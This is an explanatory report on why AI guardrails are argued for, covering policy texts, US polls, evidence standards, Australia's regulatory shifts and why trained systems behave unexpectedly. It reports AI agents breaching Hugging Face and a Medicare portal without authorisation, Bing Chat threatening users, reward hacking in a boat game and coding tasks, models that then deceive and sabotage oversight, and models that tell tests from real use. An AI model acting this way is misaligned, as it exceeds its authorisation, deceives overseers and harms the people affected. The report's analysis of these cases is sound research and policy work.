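# Why AI guardrails are argued to matter: unforeseen harms, bias, privacy and accountability, and the evidence for each

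## What AI guardrails are, and the four reasons given for them

An AI guardrail is any measure meant to keep an artificial intelligence system, or the people using it, within set limits. Some guardrails are software, some are procedures inside a company, and some are laws. Supporters usually give four reasons for them: AI systems do things nobody foresaw, they treat some groups unfairly, they expose personal information, and they make decisions nobody can explain or answer for.

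### Trained models and hand-written software

All four reasons relate to how developers build these systems. Suppose a bank wants a program to decide who gets a loan. A programmer could write the rules by hand, such as refusing anyone who has missed three payments in the past year. The rules might be foolish, but each one is in a line of code that somebody wrote.

The other way is to train a model. The programmer gathers records of past loans, including who repaid, and starts with a mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs a record through the function, compares the output with whether the borrower repaid, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Eventually the function predicts repayment fairly well, though nobody has written down the rule it applies.

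The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process on a far larger scale. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple processing units. In a network for images, the first layers might detect edges and deeper layers might detect faces. The network learns to detect these features during training, without engineers programming them in.

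When a model learns its rule from records instead of having a person write it, nobody can be certain how it will treat an applicant unlike any in those records, or look up the reason if that applicant asks for one. The records also carry any prejudice in the history they come from, and they contain many facts about real people. None of this establishes how much harm results. Old, tangled programs written by hand can also be very hard to explain.

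The loan model is an example of predictive AI, which scores or classifies people or things. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, code or actions. A newer example is the agent, a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Developers first train a generative model on billions or trillions of examples, then refine it by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. The main practical difference for guardrail designers is that a predictive model usually has one job. A hospital can check a skin-cancer detector against confirmed diagnoses, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever its users type, and no test covers all of that.

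This report distinguishes between the developer, which builds an AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use on other people. They are often different companies, as when one firm offers a customer service chatbot that runs on another firm's model. If the chatbot gives a customer false advice, the developer won't have seen the conversation and the deployer may be unable to inspect the model, so the customer can have a hard time working out who is responsible.

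### Three kinds of guardrail

A technical guardrail is software or training that blocks, changes or flags a model's inputs, outputs or actions. The simplest example is a filter, a program that checks the text going into and out of a model and blocks anything harmful. Developers can also intervene earlier by removing dangerous material from the training data.

An organisational guardrail is a procedure. One example is a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document in which a developer describes how it plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework doesn't block anything by itself, so it works only if the developer's staff follow it.

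A legal guardrail is a binding duty or ban on those who develop or deploy AI. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several practices, including the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

The word "guardrails" now covers all of these. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 paper by the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum, traces its spread. It quotes the consultancy McKinsey using "guardrails" for systems that keep a company's own AI tools in line with its policies, and Senator Chuck Schumer calling for "government-imposed guardrails". In 2024 the Australian government proposed a set of legal duties that it called guardrails. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, also uses the word to mean regulation.

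Because "guardrails" refers to three different things, people use evidence for one to support another. A test showing that a filter blocks most requests for bomb recipes is a good reason to install the filter, but it doesn't by itself justify a statute requiring filters. The case for a statute also depends on whether regulators can check compliance, how much compliance costs smaller firms, and whether users will move to a model without a filter.

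In the autumn of 2026, "guardrails" could similarly mean either company procedures or law. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that on September 29 President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and tighter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the next day, found that 91% of Americans thought it very or somewhat important that the United States "establish guardrails for AI systems". Supporters of the voluntary deal and supporters of a statute could both cite that figure. The same poll found, less ambiguously, that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

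### Guardrails or leashes

Coglianese and Crum object to the guardrail metaphor itself. A roadside guardrail follows a known route and, once installed, protects drivers without supervision. They think regulators can't mark out a safe route for AI in advance, because AI is many technologies with many uses, all changing quickly. They also think a model that behaved well last year still needs watching, because developers update models and users find new uses for them.

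Coglianese and Crum give the example of a strict ban on using race as an input. A model can infer much of the same information from postal codes, so discrimination may continue despite the ban. A developer who isn't allowed to use data on race also can't easily check whether the model is discriminating. Another drawback they identify is that a rigid rule would prevent some good uses.

They propose that lawmakers impose "leashes" instead. A leash lets a dog wander, but someone has to hold the other end. The equivalent for AI is management-based regulation, which requires each firm to run its own system for finding and controlling risks, with people overseeing the AI through training, testing and use, but doesn't prescribe the product's design.

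A leash also counts as a guardrail on the broad definition, because it is a legal duty to have an organisational procedure. The two sides disagree about prescriptive rules, but Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions. They accept that an AI-assisted braking system should pass the standard test for brakes, because everyone knows what brakes are for. Their case against such rules is strongest for general-purpose models and weakest where lawmakers can name the unwanted practice precisely, as with scraping images of faces.

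The leash also has a weakness, which one of their examples shows: it depends on human attention. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her. The human in the driver's seat was there to take over at such a moment, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. A rule that relies on human attention is only as reliable as the people watching, and under management-based regulation those people mostly work for the company being regulated.

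The choice of metaphor seems to matter somewhat. *AI is Like…*, a literature review covering 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 experiment on crime policy in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller among the "virus" readers, who gave more weight to public-health-style measures.

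### The four reasons in policy documents

The four reasons could be a convenient summary imposed on a messier debate. The policy documents suggest otherwise, with one qualification.

In October 2022 the Biden administration published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It opens by listing harms: patient-care systems that proved unsafe, ineffective or biased; hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities; and social media data collection that tracked people without their knowledge. According to the accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), people should be safe from "unsafe or ineffective systems", should not "face discrimination by algorithms", should have a say over how others use their data, and should know when an automated system is in use. The fifth principle calls for human alternatives and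 a fallback. The Blueprint had no binding legal effect, as the National Law Review noted at the time.

The AI Act is legally binding, but its recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, impose no duties by themselves. Recital 27 includes seven principles from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. These include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, named much the same concerns, including bias mitigation and data protection.

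*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) counted how often such principles appear in 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) did the same for 36 prominent documents. The table shows their counts beside the two official texts.

| Reason | The White House, 2022 | AI Act, recital 27 | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues |
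|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen harm | Safe and effective systems | Technical robustness and safety | 71% (non-maleficence) | 81% (safety and security) |
| Unfair treatment | Algorithmic discrimination protections | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Exposure of personal information | Data privacy | Privacy and data governance | 56% | 97% |
| Decisions nobody can explain or answer for | Notice and explanation | Transparency; accountability | 87% (transparency), 71% (responsibility) | 94% (transparency), 97% (accountability) |

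In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues extended the count to 200 documents and found that the same broad principles were the most common. Jobin and her co-authors found no principle that appeared in all 84 of their documents, so fairness may have appeared in every document in the smaller study partly because of which ones Fjeld's team picked. People who draft guidelines read each other's work, and few of them would leave out fairness, so a high count shows that they agree, not how often AI systems are unfair.

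The first row needs a qualification, because "safety" includes dangers that everyone foresaw, while the claim about unforeseen harm is only that AI systems surprise the people who made them. The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence for that claim. It warns of "unintended issues of control" and gives as one cause that the capabilities of the most advanced models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

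### A shift towards loss of control

Loss of control was a minor theme in 2022 and is a major one now, as the *International AI Safety Report* shows. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the team of over 30 people who write it, and over 100 experts guide the work, including nominees of governments and international organisations. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, among other things. The second, in February 2026, narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and left out those four subjects. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

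Bengio's team said it chose the narrower scope because high uncertainty at the frontier makes careful analysis more valuable there, and because other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, are to cover the broader concerns. It did not find that bias and privacy had become smaller problems. Still, someone who read only the 2026 edition would come away with a different idea of what guardrails are for than someone who read the Blueprint.

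In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Claims Journal links this and other security breaches to a promise by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, to slow work on the most advanced models.

### What the 2026 polls measured

US polls cover three of the four reasons fairly well. On control, a Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,202 adults (September 24 to 27, margin of error 3.5 points) found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI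 is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

Survey answers are most lopsided on privacy. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 71% said the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% said more secure. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, in which 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on "personal privacy and data security" over the next ten years and 6% expected a positive one. That was the worst balance of thirteen areas, though the ranking is rough because the centre had asked about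 seven of them in an earlier wave. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the result, since heavy users were exactly as pessimistic about privacy as light users, although they were far less negative about AI's overall effect on the country than people who never use it (29% against 54%).

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March edition of its series, found that 76% of 1,397 adults thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. There is a gap on bias, as Annenberg's thirteen areas include children's safety, the creative arts and household utility costs, but not discrimination.

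More Americans came to see AI as a political priority in the autumn. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%. But the share with a negative view of AI hardly changed. In February 63% told Pew that AI was advancing "too quickly", and in October 64% told the Associated Press pollsters that it was developing "too fast", though the two results are only roughly comparable because only Pew reported a "not sure" group (16%). The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Most of the people who were worried in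 the autumn had been worried already, but they had begun to think that politicians should do something about it.

All these figures measure concern. The 71% who expect their information to become less secure were making a forecast, and forecasts don't show how often records are leaked or people are wrongly refused. People also seem to answer partly from a general impression of the world. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed respondents were worried about their own.

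## What has to be true for a harm to justify a guardrail

Arguments for a guardrail usually begin with a harm, and the harm is often real. Getting from there to a particular rule takes five claims:

1. The harm occurs, or is likely to.
2. AI adds to it, beyond what would have happened without AI.
3. Existing law and market incentives leave it uncorrected.
4. The proposed guardrail would reduce it.
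5. The reduction is worth what the guardrail costs.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency starts using a predictive system to spot fraud, and in its first year the system wrongly stops 1,000 payments. The caseworkers who used to do the job wrongly stopped about 700 a year, so the system has added 300. Appeals quickly correct half of those, leaving 150. Requiring a person to check every decision would catch 60% of the remaining errors, or 90. The question is then whether sparing 90 families, rather than 1,000, is worth the checkers' salaries and slower decisions for everyone else.

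### Marginal risk

The step from 1,000 to 300 is an argument from marginal risk, the harm an AI system adds beyond the baseline. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body, makes this argument in its submission *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The Commission would compare a self-driving car with a competent, licensed human driver, because some road deaths will happen either way. It would compare a diagnostic tool with the care patients would get without it, which in remote parts of Australia may be very little. A regulator who compares AI with perfection will block systems that would have improved on what people have now.

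This is a good argument about whether to allow a system at all, but a weaker one about whether to add a guardrail. The agency's rule would have people check every decision, including the 700 mistakes that caseworkers would have made anyway, so after appeals it would spare 300 families, not 90. Similarly, even if a self-driving car is already safer than human drivers, that is no reason to leave out a cheap fix that would make it safer still.

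The baseline still matters when lawmakers decide whether a rule should single out AI. If caseworkers make most of the same mistakes, a rule about wrongly stopped payments should probably cover caseworkers too.

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is that much of it regulates outcomes, regardless of which tool produced them. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether or not they use software. The Productivity Commission adds that courts have already tested the old rules, so businesses have some idea what they mean, and that rules written for one technology go out of date quickly. It expects competition and concern for reputation to deal with some harms, and thinks negligence and consumer law may be adequate where a harm is reversible and money can compensate for it.

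But a law can apply to a harm without correcting it. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out that legislators drafted many existing laws on the assumption that humans act and make decisions. Anti-discrimination law covers biased CV-screening tools, but job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know the employer used, and those who do know may be unable to prove the bias. The Department also said that regulators can't easily find out how developers trained their models.

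The Commission proposes clarifying or amending the law that has the gap, and giving regulators enough money and training to enforce it. It would consider a new rule only if that fails. This order is sensible, but it relies on governments actually doing the first two steps. The claim that existing law suffices is also too general to test, so it is better to check whether people who suffered a particular harm have managed to get a remedy.

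### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all five claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That a harm happens, and sometimes that no law or company procedure stopped it | How often it happens, or whether people would have done as badly |
| Audits | That a particular system has a fault, such as more errors for one group | How many people the fault has hurt, or whether other systems share it |
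| Laboratory experiments | That changing one thing, such as a name or a filter, changes what the system does | Whether the same thing happens in ordinary use |
| Field studies | What a system or a guardrail changes in a real workplace | Whether the result holds elsewhere or for next year's model; very rare disasters |
| Population data | How common an outcome is and whether it is rising | Whether AI caused the change |

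Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so laboratory tests could miss a dangerous ability before release. A test may also not measure what its name suggests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many benchmarks for AI harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

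Bengio's team found many documented cases of AI-generated scams and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that researchers still know very little about what people use general-purpose models for. Without usage data, researchers can't tell whether a hundred incidents represent one in a thousand uses or one in a billion.

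The burden a guardrail imposes needs its own evidence, from compliance budgets, delayed products and services that never appeared. Those missing services are hard to count, so critics of a rule can have as much trouble proving their point as its supporters.

### How much evidence to demand

Several prominent people have argued that lawmakers should wait for better evidence before making AI rules. Casper and his co-authors collected and criticised their statements. The people quoted dispute different claims.

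Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, in 2024. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had questioned whether such models were likely to cause mass casualties, writing to him that there was little scientific evidence of this. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics, raised the same doubt about a harm said to be happening already, saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Audits can check that claim, although much depends on what counts as massive.

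Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning what it adds "relative to existing computer systems". His baseline is existing software, whereas the Productivity Commission's is a human driver, and the choice of baseline can change whether AI appears to increase harm. A new face recognition system could make fewer errors than the software it replaces and still lead to more wrongful arrests than when police had no such software, because officers run so many more searches.

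Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford take a more careful position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. As Casper and colleagues quote it, the article asks for "a high evidentiary standard" when policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". That wording doesn't rule out a limited rule based on modest evidence.

In the later paper, Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts as such evidence accumulates. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to build that consensus as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. That panel has produced six main reports in 37 years. Bommasani accepts that evidence and consensus often come slowly and wants researchers to pursue them aggressively, but a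 lawmaker who waited for such consensus before acting could wait through several generations of models.

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence lawmakers have is skewed towards finding too little harm. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler associations remain and get less attention. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth.

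They also point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. By their count, five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article had company ties that it didn't disclose, and the authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations. In the 1960s and later, tobacco and fossil fuel interests also called for more research before anyone acted.

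This part of the argument is uneven. Conflicts of interest are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. The historical cases include only dangers that proved real, though people also asked for more evidence about dangers that came to nothing. The evidence can also be skewed towards overstating harm, since journalists are more likely to report a chatbot that threatens someone than a million dull conversations. But the Bing Chat point holds up well, because if only the company knows what happened, outsiders can't produce the evidence that critics of regulation ask for.

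### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that poor evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the process rule will improve the evidence.

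The paper, published in February 2025, lists fifteen goals for such rules. Governments could protect whistleblowers and make developers register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen at the time of publication. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

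Documentation rules might also change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down a danger, because an opposing lawyer may read it aloud in court. That advice gives developers a reason not to look too hard for dangers. If the law requires every developer to write a risk assessment, and courts can compare one firm's with another's, a missing or careless assessment becomes a bigger liability than a written record of the danger.

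Casper and colleagues answer two obvious objections. The first is that fifteen requirements are a heavy burden. They reply that large developers have already promised to do the hardest of them. That may be right for OpenAI or Google, but it is weak evidence about the burden on a smaller firm. They also call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" without measuring it, and they would question a similar claim if a company made it about a risk. The second objection is that disclosure rules lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the disclosures persuaded lawmakers, and it is hard to argue that a democracy is better off without that information.

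The five claims still have to hold for process rules, though the bar is lower. A reporting rule, for instance, won't reduce harm unless someone reads the reports. Not all of the fifteen are paperwork, since labelling AI-generated content depends on working technology.

The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't say what regulators should do about them. The camps disagree mainly over whether the law should force companies to produce the evidence.

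### The evidence dilemma and the precautionary principle

Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio's team doesn't say which mistake is worse, since its mandate is to summarise the science, not recommend policy.

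One answer is the precautionary principle, which holds that a government may restrict something that could do serious damage before anyone has proved that it will. Governments have used it for chemicals, medicines, food safety and climate change. For very bad harms from AI, it would mean accepting weaker evidence that they are likely.

The main objection is that restrictions carry risks too. Suppose a government delays a diagnostic tool because nobody has shown that it is safe. If the tool would have worked, the delay harms the health of patients in a town with no specialist. A principle of avoiding uncertain dangers counts against both the tool and the delay, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. In practice, people apply it to whichever danger they noticed first, and they notice a new technology more easily than a treatment nobody received.

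Supporters can answer by narrowing the principle to harms that are catastrophic or impossible to reverse. If a government wrongly delays a product, it can usually lift the restriction later, but it can't undo a pandemic. The Productivity Commission's reasoning leaves room for this, because it is confident in negligence and consumer law only for harms that are reversible and that money can compensate. Supporters of the narrower principle still need some reason to think the catastrophe is possible, and people disagree about how good that reason has to be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject all estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI, arguing that there is no past data to calibrate them.

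### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia has debated these questions publicly and changed course twice since 2024. In September of that year, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails. It began with eight features that it said set AI apart from other software, including autonomy, opacity, speed and scale, and versatility. It then listed harms: CV-screening tools that discriminated, a man arrested after a false facial match, AI-made imitations of Aboriginal art, and almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos on the main sites in nine months of 2023.

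The guardrails would have required organisations to

- publish an accountability process
- manage risks
- secure their systems and check their data
- test models and monitor them in use
- keep a human able to intervene
- tell people when AI is involved
- let people challenge the results
- share information along the supply chain
- keep records
- certify that they comply.

The proposed guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to all general-purpose models. The Department offered three legal options: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to tie the amendments together, or passing a new AI act for the whole economy.

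The paper's evidence was good on whether harms occur and thinner on the rest. It didn't compare the CV-screening tools with human recruiters. Its closest comparison with the past was the deepfake figure, which exceeded the total for all earlier years. The Department relied mainly on what people had told it in consultations to judge whether existing law falls short. It openly discussed whether some of its guardrails would work, conceding that even the best labelling techniques have technical drawbacks and that involving a human in real time may make some systems less reliable.

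On cost, the Department argued that guardrails would help businesses because low public trust was slowing AI adoption. It also argued that copying the European Union and Canada would keep compliance costs low, but this point soon weakened because Canada's bill had failed by February 2025.

The Productivity Commission replied in October 2024. It disputed the baseline, warning that comparing AI with zero risk would capture many low-risk uses, but it didn't deny that AI causes harm. It thought existing law should come first, and it wanted an estimate of net benefit before any new rule. For general-purpose models, it advised the government to "wait and see", since rules based on guesses about future harm would either miss the harm or be too broad. The Department's paper had already argued that by the time anyone can foresee such a harm, it may be too late to prevent it. The Commission ruled out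 only the new AI act and was willing to consider the two routes that would have put guardrails into existing laws.

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails. Its National AI Plan made existing laws, which it described as largely technology-neutral, the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and promised an AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the institute would get A$29.9 million and that feedback on the guardrails proposal had helped to shape the plan. The plan accepted that AI was harming people, including women and girls targeted by AI-facilitated abuse. So the government had changed its mind about whether existing law was adequate, after calling the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" in 2024.

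In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) thought cost had more to do with it, since the plan's main aim was to attract investment in data centres. They also said the government's confidence in existing law would be more credible if it had a plan for its backlog of reforms, which included privacy, consumer protection and automated decisions by government agencies. Reform of automated decisions had been urgent since Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments people didn't owe. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, similarly said that the limits of existing law the government had identified years earlier were still there.

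A few months before the plan, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety asked 64 experts whether current measures were adequate against five threats from general-purpose AI. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 80% said the measures were inadequate against AI agents taking unauthorised actions. The survey was weak evidence because it recorded opinion and the group wanted regulation, but the threat was well chosen.

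On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the public-facing statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health system, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. In the meantime ministers were still defending the plan. In July, *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), from the website of the independent MP Kate Chaney, quoted the assistant minister Andrew Charlton as saying safety would rest on "laws that already exist", strengthened where necessary. That month the government announced mandatory rules for large data centres, but they concern power and water, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains.

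The government also began work on the backlog. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a 20 July list of priorities that included privacy, consumer protection, safety at work and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. In August, parliament set up a committee to review whether existing laws were adequate.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing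 disclosure of safety frameworks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. The standards still need legislation, and the government had not yet said how large the fines would be.

The breach is most relevant to whether existing law is enough. According to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it isn't clear that the agent's intrusion broke any Australian law, and nearly three months passed before the government heard about it. A duty to report incidents would plausibly have shortened that delay. It is much less certain that the standards would prevent another breach. One incident on a statistics portal is evidence of what an agent can do, but weaker evidence of how much damage agents are doing.

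Both sides of the 2024 argument can cite the episode as support. The Productivity Commission had advised the government to wait and deal with real risks as they emerged, which is roughly what happened. Supporters of guardrails can reply that the first warning might have been far worse than a raid on a statistics portal.

The new standards are mostly process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although by Casper and colleagues' count the European Union already had rules on risk assessment and incident reporting in early 2025. The standards are much narrower than the ten guardrails because they apply only to companies at the frontier. They don't cover an employer's use of an ordinary predictive system to screen CVs, which is among the harms on the Department's 2024 list. That use is still subject to existing law and whatever results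 from the July priorities.

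## Unforeseen consequences: why trained systems do things nobody planned

A consequence of an AI system is unforeseen if nobody who built, deployed or approved the system expected it. Often they could have, because the information was available but nobody put it together. Some unforeseen consequences are also unforeseeable, meaning nobody could have predicted them with the knowledge and methods of the time. If somebody predicted a problem and the people in charge went ahead anyway, the problem wasn't unforeseen, though they may later describe it that way.

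In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It outscored human players without finishing the race. The researchers hadn't foreseen this, but they could have by checking whether a boat could score well without finishing.

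Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger foresaw its loss. The night before the launch, they argued against flying in such cold weather because the rubber seals might fail, but their managers overruled them.

Truly unforeseeable consequences are harder to find. The best candidate in AI is probably from early 2025, when researchers found that training a chatbot to write insecure computer code could also lead it to praise Nazis. Even that may have been unforeseeable only at the time, because researchers have since found partial ways to predict it.

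The sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of unforeseen consequences in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). The first two are ignorance and error, especially the error of assuming that what worked before will work in new conditions. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other effects, or feel that their values require an action whatever it leads to. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it is about. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped to prevent that misery by encouraging them to organise. Similarly, publishing an AI safety test can change the behaviour it measures when developers train their models on its questions.

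Different causes call for different guardrails. Compulsory testing can catch errors like the one with the boat. Protecting whistleblowers could help when managers ignore a warning. Neither does much about ignorance, because people may not learn what they were missing until the system is in use.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in 1980 described what became known as the dilemma of control. He wrote that people know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it early, but that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

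The dilemma doesn't always hold. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its underlying assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares it with decades of environmental and safety regulation, much of which succeeded. Governments cut car emissions after millions of polluting cars were already on the roads, which was possible partly because new engines still emit familiar gases. Control has been harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit all three.

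### Rewarding the wrong thing

The boat is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. When developers can't measure their goal directly, they choose a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy. At first the goal and the proxy tend to improve together. Eventually the model may produce something that raises the proxy without serving the goal, and training reinforces it just as strongly because it measures only the proxy.

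Almost any measure can go wrong this way. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that people rate highly, they may get flattery. If they reward a coding model for passing tests, it may write a program that recognises the test cases and does nothing else.

The effects of training can spread beyond the task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored zero on the researchers' main test for malicious behaviour, but they were more likely than before to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight.

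### Unfamiliar conditions

Trained systems can also behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training data. Many rules can fit the same records, and training arrives at one of them. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, nobody can tell whether it is the rule the developers intended. In unfamiliar cases the rules give different answers, and the model may produce a wrong one with no sign that anything has changed.

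In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. The networks could also identify the hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, recognising the hospital helps a network predict pneumonia, and testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals won't reveal that shortcut.

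Larger and more varied training sets reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading general-purpose systems still struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems, and perform worse in languages less common in their training data.

### Interaction and scale

Some failures appear only when a system interacts with users or other systems. Each reply from a chatbot becomes part of the input for its next reply, so a long conversation can lead to failures that testing one question at a time would miss. Coglianese and Crum cite a Microsoft statement that Bing Chat was easily steered off track in sessions of 15 or more questions.

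Systems can also react to each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first's, so each full round raised the prices by about 27%. A $100 book repriced this way once a day would pass $20 million in under two months. Both programs followed the simple rules their owners had given them, so this kind of surprise doesn't require a trained model.

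Scale also matters for a simpler reason. A loan officer's blind spot affects customers at one branch, but a flaw in a model that every branch uses affects customers at all of them at once.

### Narrow training with broad effects

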